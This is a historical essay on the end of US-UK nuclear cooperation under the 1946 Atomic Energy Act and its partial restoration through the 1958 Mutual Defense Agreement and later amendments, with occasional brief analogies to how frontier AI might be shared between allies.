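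Gouzenko's papers led to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal and had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. British police arrested him in March 1946, and in May a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case hurt Britain's position because he had learned what he knew through the allied exchange. It also hurt the American scientists campaigning for openness. Nunn May pleaded social responsibility, and Brown observes that this plea was on its face indistinguishable from many opinions in the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The title of Section 10 of the bill soon changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

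The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

Attlee's long June telegram therefore reached Washington six days after the Senate had acted. Truman writes that he could not reply because he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had finished. He adds that any bill Congress passed was already certain to restrict cooperation seriously. The British had told him they feared this while the bill was pending, but his account mentions no attempt to get them an exception.

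### What the Act prohibited

Section 10 of the Act opened with the principle that the United States would exchange no information with other nations about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place. The section also encouraged the spread of scientific and technical information, but only as far as defence and security allowed.

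This express ban covered industrial uses, while weapon designs came under the separate rules on restricted data. Information in the fields those rules covered was restricted without an official having to mark it secret, whether the government or a private company had produced it. It stayed restricted until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. A law on frontier AI written the same way could cover a company's test results from the moment they existed.

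The penalties depended on the offender's intent. Disclosing restricted data in order to give a foreign nation an advantage carried up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The maximum was ten years and $10,000 if the offender only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. Death or life imprisonment was possible only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Brown correctly describes disclosure as "punishable by death", but an engineer who gave plant drawings to a British colleague out of loyalty to the wartime partnership would not have faced execution. He could still have faced twenty years in prison, because helping Britain's programme meant giving a foreign nation an advantage.

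The Act allowed sharing to resume under later agreements if Congress approved them. The Washington memorandum could not qualify because it predated the Act and Congress had never approved it.

### How much was left to end

The Atomic Energy Commission began work on 1 January 1947. The UK Defence Journal article says all nuclear cooperation ended that day, after declining steadily through 1946. By Attlee's account, the supply of information had already stopped once, at the end of the war, and in April 1946 Truman had refused outright to share the plant designs. The Act therefore cut off very little engineering information that was still being shared.

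The Act made the refusal much harder to reverse. Through the spring of 1946, Truman could still have told his officials to send the designs, which was roughly what Attlee wanted. After the Act took effect, he would have needed Congress's approval.

Some of the partnership also survived. The Combined Policy Committee met on 31 July 1946, the day before Truman signed the Act. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that it met again on 3 February 1947, with the secretary of state presiding and the British ambassador present. The committee approved the July minutes at that meeting, which suggests it had not met in between.

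Joint control of uranium also continued, on better terms for Britain. In July 1945 the committee had assigned all the jointly bought uranium to the United States while the war lasted. A later paper, the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, notes that this policy would leave Britain without a reserve. In July 1946, while the McMahon bill was going through the House, the two countries agreed to split new ore equally.

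Holmes (2016) writes in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* that for nearly fifteen years the relationship "did not exist in any meaningful way". That fits the exchange of weapon designs but is too sweeping for the relationship as a whole, because Britain and the United States were still dividing up most of the world's available uranium.

### Why the exchange stopped

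The timing limits how much espionage can explain the end of sharing. Truman already knew about the Canadian network when he signed the promise of full cooperation. American and British officials also signed the UKUSA signals intelligence pact in the same week that police arrested Nunn May, so the scandal did not stop them sharing other secrets. The pact was probably unaffected because Congress had no vote on it and the public did not know it existed. The spy cases damaged atomic cooperation because Congress debated it openly, and opponents of exchange could use the cases in their arguments.

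Hopes for international control carried more weight with the administration. In the spring of 1946, American officials did not want a private agreement with Britain to compromise the talks on international control. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal, would have given the United Nations control of dangerous atomic activities everywhere, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. Holmes names the plan's failure as the first of two blows to the relationship, the other being the Act. But by Holmes's own dates, the plan stalled in 1947 and fell in 1948, after Congress had passed the Act.

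Attlee did not think this was a good reason. He argued that wartime cooperation could continue until a wider system replaced it, and the Americans had accepted the same reasoning for uranium. At the December 1945 meeting, Groves described the Trust's policy as seeking exclusive control of uranium deposits wherever they were. Patterson saw no alternative to keeping that policy until the powers reached a wider arrangement, and Byrnes and Bush agreed. If a secret attempt to corner the world's uranium was compatible with the United Nations talks, it is hard to see why sharing reactor designs with Britain was not. According to the *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, Attlee told other Commonwealth leaders in the first half of 1946 that he doubted international inspection would work.

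A belief in a lasting American monopoly helps to explain why the two subjects were treated so differently. On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the countries in the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, and that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. Anyone who accepted this report could expect the monopoly to last for years. The Americans needed British help to control the ore, because the British Empire held 60 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits suited to early development, but they could keep the engineering knowledge to themselves without help.

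Roitto (2015) draws a harsher conclusion, that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to improve their own position after the war. Attlee complained more mildly that they cooperated where it benefited them. That pattern is consistent with Roitto's conclusion but doesn't prove the motive. American officials also had a military reason to keep plutonium plants out of Britain, and the vulnerability they worried about was real.

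The fight over civilian control probably made the Act stricter about sharing information. McMahon and his supporters wanted to keep the army from running the programme, and Groves was attacking their bill as weak on security. By tightening the rules on information, they could answer him without giving the generals control of the commission. This is an inference from the sequence of events, not a documented bargain. If it is right, Britain lost access partly as a side effect of a domestic American dispute in which neither side had a reason to defend that access.

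### McMahon's regret

McMahon later apologized to Churchill and blamed the Act on Congress's ignorance of the wartime promise. Roosevelt's secrecy alone does not explain that ignorance, because he had been dead for more than a year when the Act passed, and several people who knew about the Quebec Agreement were still in government. The printed hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) show that one of them, Groves, testified before McMahon on 28 November, twelve days after the date on the paper he had signed with Anderson. Groves could hardly have described a secret agreement in a public session, but the administration had eight more months to brief the senators privately before Congress passed the Act, still unaware of the agreement.

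Briefing the senators might not have helped Britain much. By April, Truman held that neither the Quebec Agreement nor the November memorandum obliged him to supply plant designs, so the senators would have heard about the British claim from an administration that rejected it. Britain's strongest document was the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, and the Americans had only a photocopy of it.

Congress's response to learning of the Quebec Agreement is better evidence than McMahon's apology. After the 1947 disclosure, the administration consulted the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, of which McMahon was a member, before it reopened talks with Britain. Those talks ended the British veto. McMahon became the committee's chairman in 1949, and the ban on sharing weapon designs was still in force when he died in 1952. Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened by 1947, so the comparison with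 1946 is imperfect. An earlier disclosure might have persuaded McMahon to write a narrow exception for Britain and Canada into his first draft, but that exception would have had to survive the spy scandal of February 1946.

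## Britain without American nuclear data, 1946 to 1957

After the Act, Britain set out to build its own bomb and kept asking the Americans for help. The two efforts often conflicted, because the British weapons programme was one reason American officials were wary of sharing.

### The decision of January 1947

On 8 January 1947 a small committee of British ministers secretly decided to develop an atomic bomb. The main economic ministers were absent. Brown writes that Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded the committee by arguing that "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". Holmes cites cabinet papers from December 1946 in which Attlee preferred international control but, if that failed, ruled out accepting an American monopoly.

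The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos came home knowing a good deal about bomb design. But the American plutonium plant at Hanford had stayed closed to them, so British engineers had to work out plutonium production largely for themselves. They built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, which began operating in October 1950 and June 1951. The government told Parliament about the weapons programme on 12 May 1948.

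### Uranium in exchange for information

By late 1947 the Americans wanted to negotiate because the United Nations talks had stalled, the American programme was short of uranium, and leading members of Congress had learned about the Quebec Agreement. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November meeting with two of those members, Arthur Vandenberg, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told them he meant to end Britain's veto over American use of the bomb and move most of Britain's uranium, about 3,250 tons, to North America. He said the veto came partly from a British fear that an enemy would retaliate against Britain if the Americans used the bomb in Europe.

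Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery. Vandenberg said he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed to get what he wanted from the British.

Lovett did not want to trade aid for uranium openly. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he told his colleagues that no British government could give up such an important asset for a sum that would barely ease its financial crisis. The 1946 Act made offering information difficult too. Vannevar Bush thought that what the British wanted might count as basic scientific information, which the Act allowed the government to exchange. Herbert Marks, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, doubted it. He said Congress had written that clause mainly to govern what the Commission declassified, and that it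 did not authorize secret exchanges with allies. Forrestal was willing to defend any exchange that benefited the United States on the grounds that it promoted national security, the Act's stated purpose.

The Americans eventually resumed some of the exchange that had stopped in 1946. They did so without amending the Act, once the agencies agreed to interpret it as allowing this.

The talks opened on 10 December. According to State Department minutes, Lovett told the British and Canadians that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep atomic matters out of the congressional debate on European aid. The implied threat to that aid was clear. By Lovett's account, the British arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of their uranium, went home halfway through to consult, and returned ready to release much of it. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*,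 a draft of his report to the joint committee, Lovett (1948) attributes the change to frank discussion of the needs of Western defence, though the aid bill probably helped too.

On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a modus vivendi, an informal arrangement meant to last until they could agree on something permanent. Its main terms were these:

- The wartime agreements lapsed, with a few exceptions such as joint uranium buying. Britain lost its veto over the bomb and the Hyde Park promise. It also escaped the clause that had left its commercial rights to the American president.
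- The United States would take the whole output of the Belgian Congo's uranium for 1948 and 1949. It could also draw on Britain's stock if American reserves ran low.
- The three countries would exchange information in nine technical areas, as far as their laws allowed. These included detecting distant nuclear explosions and designing reactors that put their power to use. Weapon design was not on the list.
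- Each would consult the others before passing secret atomic information to anyone else. The Quebec Agreement had required consent.

Britain also obtained recognition for limited exchanges with Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. It could, for example, give New Zealand the design of a small research reactor at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. But these exchanges were subject to "the principle of current usability", so Britain was now restricting partners with smaller programmes by a rule close to the one James Conant had applied to Britain in 1943.

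Each representative said that his government intended to proceed on the basis of the modus vivendi, and the secretaries put the text in the minutes without anyone signing it. In February 1946 the Americans had turned down a British proposal for almost exactly this procedure. Lovett's lawyers now advised that an informal, interim arrangement did not need a Senate vote. Unlike Roosevelt, though, the administration had consulted the congressional committee first.

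Lovett told the committee that the information terms were "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States stood to learn more than it gave. He was trying to persuade legislators who disliked sharing, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The Americans had plainly needed an agreement on uranium. A Commission official told Vandenberg and Hickenlooper that some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without one.

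This suggests that Britain gave up its best bargaining chip for little in return. However, holding out would have put American aid at risk when Britain badly needed it, and the British hadn't asked for much information. When Commission staff sounded out British and Canadian scientists in November 1947, the scientists' requests had seemed moderate.

### What the exchange produced

American scientists went to Britain for the first substantial visit under the new terms. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) record that David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, was pleased in July with how much the British had told them about reactor design. Work on detecting distant explosions had not started, and a representative of the American defence department, which was responsible for it, apologised for the delay.

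The visit also caused trouble. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) show that the visitors reported a British plutonium programme that they thought pointed towards weapons. The Commission asked to meet the secretaries of state and defence to discuss this, although the British government had announced its weapons work in Parliament seven weeks earlier. Lovett argued that the news should not affect existing arrangements, and the others agreed. But they also decided that the United States should not propose adding to the nine areas.

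Lovett had promised frequent, informal meetings when the talks opened. After adopting the modus vivendi, the committee did not meet in full again for six months, until July, and it did not approve the minutes of that meeting until September 1949.

Giving up the veto soon mattered more than it had seemed to in January. American bombers arrived in Britain during the Berlin crisis of 1948, and Britain had no formal say over when they might take off with atomic bombs. According to Brown, British planners also did not know the American air plan, which made it hard to prepare the country's defences. In December 1950, after Truman had spoken loosely about using the bomb in Korea, Attlee flew to Washington. Truman told him he had not authorised its use. He was ready to promise to seek British consent before any such order, but Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, restrained him, and Attlee went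 home without a firm written commitment.

### The 1949 talks and the spies

In 1949 Britain and the United States discussed combining their nuclear programmes. The Americans offered to make bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own weapons work. Britain would probably have had bombs sooner that way, but most of them would have stayed in North America, and the British chiefs of staff did not want to depend on another country for such a weapon. Britain proposed instead to limit its programme, without ending it, in return for some American bombs.

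The first Soviet test, announced in September 1949, gave Britain and the United States reasons to pool their efforts, but Hickenlooper, Vandenberg and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, still opposed the idea. On 2 February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos and by then headed theoretical physics at Harwell. Acheson later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office.

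Fuchs's arrest ended the talks, but Brown thinks they were unlikely to succeed anyway, because the Americans already had what they wanted from the modus vivendi. The case gave opponents of a joint programme an argument very hard to answer, since Fuchs had learned his secrets through the wartime exchange and British security had then let him take a senior post in Britain.

In the autumn of 1950 Bruno Pontecorvo, a Harwell physicist, defected to the Soviet Union. Two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, did the same in May 1951. Burgess had recently served at the Washington embassy but had no atomic role. Maclean had handled atomic energy matters there from 1944 to 1948 and had been a joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee.

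Maclean was one of the two British members of the group that drafted the modus vivendi, and in March 1948 he told the State Department that Britain was working on weapons. He would not have known how to build a bomb, but he had seen how much uranium each country held and needed. The Soviet Union could have used those figures to estimate how fast the Americans could make weapons.

Britain tightened its security partly to win back American trust. Holmes argues that the pursuit of American nuclear data influenced domestic policy, including the new practice of positive vetting, in which investigators actively looked into an official's background. If he is right, Britain's exclusion from that data also burdened its civil servants, many of whom had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

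### The first British bomb

Churchill returned to office in October 1951, confident that he could shame Truman into giving Britain a reasonable share of the results. His visit to Washington the following January achieved nothing tangible. On 3 October 1952 Britain became the third country to test a nuclear weapon, exploding a plutonium bomb inside the hull of a ship off the Montebello Islands in Western Australia. The yield was equivalent to about 25 kilotons of TNT.

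Some in London had hoped that Britain's first atomic test would persuade the Americans to share nuclear data. A month later, the United States tested its first hydrogen device, a type that gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb like Britain's. Britain was again years behind, having only just reached the American position of 1945.

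It is hard to measure how much exclusion held Britain back. Britain tested its first bomb a little over seven years after the Americans and its first fully successful hydrogen bomb five years after theirs, but those gaps overstate the effect of the Act because Britain was also short of money and materials and would have needed its own plants even with American drawings. Production was also slow, and Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956.

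### The partial reopenings

Congress loosened the ban in stages. An amendment of October 1951 let the Atomic Energy Commission share restricted data on treating uranium ore, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but not on designing or manufacturing weapons. The president had to approve each arrangement, the joint committee had to receive thirty days' notice, and the Commission had to judge the recipient's security adequate. The security condition was awkward for Britain because Maclean had fled five months earlier.

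Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the 1946 Act treated America's NATO allies unreasonably. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced it and allowed some sharing of military information. Allies could now receive the data they needed to draw up defence plans, train their forces to use and defend against atomic weapons, and assess an enemy's atomic capabilities. They could learn a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield and effects, as long as this did not reveal anything important about how its nuclear parts worked. An ally could therefore design an aircraft to carry an American bomb.

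The 1954 Act required a formal agreement with each country before any exchange. On 15 June 1955 Britain and the United States signed two agreements, one for civil uses of atomic energy and one for the military data the Act allowed to be shared. Brown sees few practical benefits for Britain in the changes under Eisenhower, partly because Strauss, now the president's atomic adviser, was consistently less generous than Eisenhower. Still, each step put Congress's consent to some sharing into law, which the modus vivendi had not done.

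### How far informal co-operation continued

The break was arguably never as complete as the law suggests. The allies went on buying uranium together, and the Combined Policy Committee survived. They also worked together on atomic intelligence, meaning information about other countries' nuclear activities. The National Security Archive lists a March 1951 memorandum on technical co-operation with Britain and Canada in this field, written by the U.S. Air Force office that detected foreign nuclear tests. Co-operation was therefore still under discussion a year after Fuchs's arrest. In the summer of 1956 the U.S. Air Force decided to share some of its target plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were coming into service.

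Most of this sharing served an American need. The United States wanted ore, information about Soviet tests, and a British bomber force that would not duplicate its own attacks. None of it gave Britain weapon designs. The best evidence that Britain did not get them some other way is that it spent years developing a hydrogen bomb by trial and error, which it would have had little reason to do if it had American designs.

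Under Project E, which began in 1957, the United States supplied atomic bombs for British aircraft until Britain had enough of its own. American personnel kept custody of the bombs, so Britain could use them only as long as the United States agreed. An ally with hosted access to an AI model would similarly depend on the host's continued consent.

### The hydrogen bomb and Sputnik

The British cabinet decided to develop a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Churchill argued that Britain needed the most modern nuclear weapons to keep its influence as a world power and help prevent a major war. Brown adds that British leaders feared American recklessness as well as a Soviet attack, and hoped their own bomb would help them restrain the United States and deter the Soviet Union.

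Britain held four tests in the central Pacific in 1957:

| Date | Type of device | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Hydrogen bomb design | 300 kilotons |
| 31 May | Large fission bomb | 720 kilotons |
| 19 June | Hydrogen bomb design | 200 kilotons |
| 8 November | Hydrogen bomb design | 1.8 megatons (1,800 kilotons) |

The two hydrogen designs tested in May and June fell well short of the megaton Britain was aiming for. The November test was the first full success.

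By then relations with Washington had recovered from the Suez crisis of late 1956, when the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt and nuclear negotiations stopped. Negotiations resumed early in 1957 under a new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who had known Eisenhower during the war. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles were ahead of American ones and made Washington fear for the safety of its nuclear forces. Six days later a fire at Windscale permanently shut down both of the original plutonium reactors.

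Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", and suggested that the two countries pool more of their efforts. Strauss was passing through London, and the British briefed him and won him over. Macmillan soon went to Washington, and on 25 October he and Eisenhower issued a Declaration of Common Purpose. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act to permit "close and fruitful collaboration of scientists and engineers" from Britain, the United States and other friendly countries.

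Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb two weeks after this promise, which counts against the idea that it earned the promise by mastering the weapon. The earlier tests may have helped by showing that Britain was getting close. But Britain's 1952 atomic bomb test had had little effect in Washington, and Sputnik had since made the Americans feel that they needed help too.

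## The US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958

Eisenhower kept the promise he had made to Macmillan after Sputnik. An amendment to the Atomic Energy Act became law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed an agreement under it in Washington the next day. They must have settled most of the text while Congress was still considering the bill. The agreement, usually called the Mutual Defense Agreement, is still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes it as the United States' most comprehensive agreement of its kind.

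### The "substantial progress" test

The amendment allowed the president to authorise exchanges of restricted data on the design of atomic weapons, which Congress had prohibited since 1946. The conditions appear in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and still apply:

- The ally must have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
- It must need the data to improve its own ability to design, develop or make them.
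- It must be contributing substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement, such as NATO.
- The president must determine that the exchange will promote the common defence and pose no unreasonable risk to it.

The section does not define "substantial progress" or assign anyone to certify it separately. In practice, whoever has the power to authorise the exchange makes that judgment. An executive order has since delegated that power to the secretaries of defense and energy. In Britain's case, the two governments wrote the finding into the agreement's preamble, which states that both countries had made substantial progress.

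Britain was the only ally that could have qualified in 1958, because no other had tested a nuclear bomb. France tested its first in February 1960 but did not receive the same terms as Britain. According to a statement in U.S. congressional hearings, France's 1961 agreement was "essentially the same" as those of other NATO allies. U.S. officials may have thought France had not made enough progress, or they may not have wanted to help the French programme. Either reason would be consistent with the law, which permits the president to share data with a qualifying ally but does not require it.

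The test rewarded only allies that had already built the bomb. There was a reasonable argument for this, since giving designs to a country that already has bombs does not create another nuclear power. The test also resembled the rule James Conant wrote in 1943, which limited Britain to information it could use. Britain failed Conant's rule because it was not building plants. By 1958 it had its own reactors, weapons laboratory and bombs, so much the same reasoning supported sharing with it.

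Congress put military reactors in a separate clause that did not require an ally to have made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. An ally without nuclear weapons could therefore receive American data on submarine reactors if the other conditions were met. The U.S. Code makes the same distinction for nuclear material, requiring substantial progress for material for weapons but not for reactor fuel.

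### What the two governments promised

The agreement took effect on 4 August 1958. Its original text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), has twelve articles.

Article II covers information in two parts. The first lists five purposes: making defence plans, training personnel, assessing what an enemy could do, developing delivery systems such as aircraft and missiles, and developing military reactors. Britain and the United States decide jointly what information these purposes require. The second part covers other secrets about the weapons themselves, which Britain had wanted most. The supplier consults the recipient and then decides alone whether the recipient needs the information to improve its own weapons, so the United States has the final word on what it gives Britain under this part.

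Article I also requires each country to determine, before sharing, that doing so will promote its own defence and security without unreasonable risk. The promise to exchange is a good deal weaker than it first looks, because either government can refuse a particular request on security grounds without breaking the agreement.

In Article III, the United States promised to let a person or corporation sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with spare parts and the classified information needed to design, manufacture and operate it. The article also provided for replacement fuel for ten years. Britain bought the plant from Westinghouse and put it in HMS *Dreadnought*, its first nuclear submarine.

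This is probably the closest parallel in the nuclear agreements to frontier AI models, which also belong to companies. The American government could include reactor technology it did not own in an agreement with an ally, because it only had to promise a licence. But a licence works only if the company is willing to sell, and nothing in Article III would have forced it to.

Neither the 1958 text nor the current one lets either country transfer a complete atomic weapon. But in 1959 the governments added Article III bis, which covers materials and parts. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* reproduces the article's current text. The United States supplies non-nuclear parts for atomic weapons, enriched uranium, and nuclear material for use in British weapons. Britain supplies nuclear material and equipment in return.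 The article leaves quantities, timing and terms for later agreement.

The rest of the agreement mostly concerns the protection of what the two countries share:

- **Security.** Neither country may let its standards fall below those in effect when the agreement began. The supplier can also specify which categories of people may see a particular item.
- **Use.** The recipient may use what it gets only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless they agree on a civil use.
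- **Inventions.** If British government scientists invent something using American secrets, Britain has to hand over the American rights to the invention, while keeping a free licence for its own government's use. The same applies in reverse.
- **Passing on.** Neither may give the other's secrets to a third country without authorisation, unless the supplier has said that it has already given that country the same information.

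Article XII keeps the agreement in force until both governments agree to end it, but either can end the article on information sharing unilaterally. This requires a year's notice and can take effect only at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year period after that. The earliest possible date was therefore in August 1968. An American president who had just missed the notice deadline might have to wait nearly six years to end the article under these terms.

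Congress could end the exchange faster by repealing the 1958 amendment. Under Article V each country cooperates "in accordance with its applicable laws", so American officials would then have to stop sharing weapon designs at once. The text doesn't protect Britain against a repeat of 1946. Unlike in 1946, however, Congress knows about the exchange and has approved it, so a repeal would have to be deliberate.

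### What Canada got

Canada signed its own agreement with the United States on 22 May 1959. Much of the text matches the British agreement word for word (Government of Canada, 1959). The preamble refers to Canada's contributions to mutual defence but omits any mention of progress on weapons, because Canada had no weapons programme.

| Subject | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Data for planning, training and delivery systems | Yes | Yes |
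| Data to improve the ally's own weapons | Yes | No |
| Military reactors | Data, and the sale of one submarine plant | Data; a reactor only if the two countries amended the agreement |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | Yes, from 1959 | No, only parts from elsewhere in the weapon system |
| Nuclear material for weapons | Yes, from 1959 | No |

Canada had supplied uranium for the wartime project and had been open with the Americans after the war, but neither counted under the 1958 test. Canadian forces could learn to operate with American weapons and defend against an enemy's, but Canada could not learn how to make nuclear weapons.

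Canada's rule on passing secrets to other countries was also stricter. Before Canada could share American information with another country, the United States had to confirm that it had met all the requirements of American law for sharing it with that country directly. Otherwise, Washington could have used Canada to pass a secret to a government it could not legally tell. The current text of the British agreement has the same condition.

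### The first meetings

British and American weapons experts met in Washington on 25 August 1958, three weeks after the agreement took effect. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958), now declassified with deletions, describes what each side brought.

The Americans described the weapons they had in production or soon would have. They gave the size, weight, shape and yield of each, the amount of nuclear material in it, its mechanical and electrical design, and its safeguards against accidental explosion. The British gave similar information and then described two small fission devices, one of which they had already tested. By the end of the three-day meeting, the Americans thought it "obvious" that British research was advanced in both fission and hydrogen weapons.

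At a second meeting, in Albuquerque in September, the Americans handed over blueprints, material specifications and test data. These covered the XW-47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, and several versions of the Mark 28, a hydrogen bomb that had begun to enter the American stockpile only that quarter. The British supplied similar information about their high-yield fission bomb, a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb and several designs in development.

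The Commission judged that Britain's two-stage hydrogen devices, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion stage, matched American knowledge of about 1954 or 1955. In another area, whose name the censors deleted, the British were level with the Americans of 1956 or slightly ahead of them. Britain was therefore roughly two to four years behind. The Americans did not want to adopt any complete British weapon, but they found specific developments that might improve their own weapons.

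The Commission's limited praise for British work is fairly credible. It was writing for the congressional committee that oversaw it and had a reason to make the new exchange look worthwhile, yet it admitted that no British weapon was worth copying.

The exchange quickly spread beyond designs. Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a British test at Christmas Island in September, and the Americans invited British observers to tests in Nevada the following month. A third meeting covered the instruments used to measure explosions. At a fourth, in late October, the two sides compared intelligence on Soviet weapons before disarmament talks opened in Geneva. Britain had been asking for cooperation on roughly this scale since 1945, and the two countries put it in place in about three months.

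### Warheads, working groups and barter

Britain adopted the American Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and built its own version, code-named Red Snow. This saved Britain from having to perfect its own design, but it also gave British designers less reason to develop a hydrogen warhead independently, and the next generation of British weapons would start from American work.

Routine exchange moved into joint working groups (JOWOGs), in which specialists from both countries work on a single subject such as explosives or computing. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the main participants today are the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The two countries no longer simply copy each other's warheads. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency described the W93, a possible new American warhead, as "separate but parallel" to Britain's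 replacement submarine warhead.

The working groups are probably a large part of why the agreement has lasted. The Quebec Agreement relied on a committee of senior officials who met irregularly after the war, and the Hyde Park promise had nobody to carry it out. The 1958 agreement gives hundreds of scientists and engineers a regular reason to deal with each other, and they can judge the value of the exchange for themselves.

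The two countries also traded nuclear materials. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and in return received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the power of a bomb. The trade suited both sides because British reactors could make plutonium, while the United States already had the enormous plants needed to enrich uranium on a large scale. Britain now depended partly on another country's enrichment plants, as Lord Cherwell had feared in 1941, but it could offer plutonium in exchange.

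### Renewal, and the end of the expiry date

Only the agreement's provisions for transferring materials and parts had an expiry date, although news of its "renewal" every few years gave the impression that all of it was about to lapse. The two governments extended these provisions periodically, most recently every ten years, and updated the text at the same time. By late 2024 they had amended the agreement ten times.

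The tenth amendment, signed in July 2024, removed the expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 2024). Other articles allow Britain to supply naval reactor technology to the United States as well as receive it, and extend the submarine provisions to other naval vessels. The governments must settle disagreements by consultation, without an outside arbiter.

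The amendment also requires both countries, if the agreement ends, to keep protecting the secrets they have received and not to pass them on freely. It does not require them to return the secrets, which is sensible, since nobody can hand back knowledge of a warhead design. An agreement to share AI training methods would face the same difficulty.

President Joe Biden sent the amendment to Congress, where two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent proposed using the annual defence bill to extend the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. In Britain, the amendment would go through automatically unless either house of Parliament passed a resolution against it by 23 October. Seven MPs asked for a debate because they thought the extension violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government answered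 that the treaty bans transfers of nuclear weapons, which the 1958 agreement also rules out.

The House of Lords committee that examines treaties was more concerned about losing its regular review of the agreement. At its hearing, Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence director, called many of the changes housekeeping, but he withdrew the word after Lord Boateng asked whether it applied to ending a procedure for parliamentary scrutiny (International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). He also conceded that keeping the review clause would have been no great disadvantage, though he expected the Americans to object.

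The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to East Carolina University's library catalogue entry for *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*. That was nine days after Donald Trump won his second presidential election. The NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation*, written while the change was still going through, suggests that the Biden administration may have wanted to protect the relationship from such a result. If so, the protection is limited, because although a president can no longer let the materials provisions lapse, his officials can still decide under Article I that a particular transfer is too risky. The amendment also didn't change the exit clause for information sharing, which, under the 1958 wording, can next be used in August 2028.

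### How easily could the Americans stop?

In September 1987 British officials wrote a memorandum for the defence secretary on what obligations the United States had to keep helping Britain and how easily it could withdraw that help. The NonPro Archive quotes the memorandum's conclusion that the exchange of information was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility".

The officials were less worried about submarine missiles, which Britain buys from the United States under the separate Polaris Sales Agreement. According to the memorandum, the American obligations under that agreement were as secure as Britain could reasonably expect. This difference makes sense because a sale commits the supplier to deliver a particular thing for a price, while information exchange depends on American officials continuing to approve individual British requests.

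The memorandum also cited a precedent from between 1963 and 1971, when the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters". The NonPro Archive connects this with a halt in British nuclear testing. The dates fit only loosely, because Britain carried out underground tests in Nevada in 1964 and 1965, but the general explanation is plausible, since Britain had less to offer when it was testing less.

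Washington reduced its support for Britain without ending the agreement, which stayed in force throughout. Washington could not have ended the information article alone before August 1968, and by then the reduced support had lasted for years. Anyone who judged the relationship by the agreement's legal status would have missed the change.

British officials usually argue that mutual benefit makes a withdrawal unlikely. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that the Americans get "huge value" from the scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Few people are qualified to do this work, so it would be hard for the Americans to replace a second group that can check their own scientists' reasoning. He added that the United States thinks its own security benefits from Britain remaining a nuclear power. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* also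 describes the benefit as considerable and mutual, and says the agreement has significantly reduced British costs.

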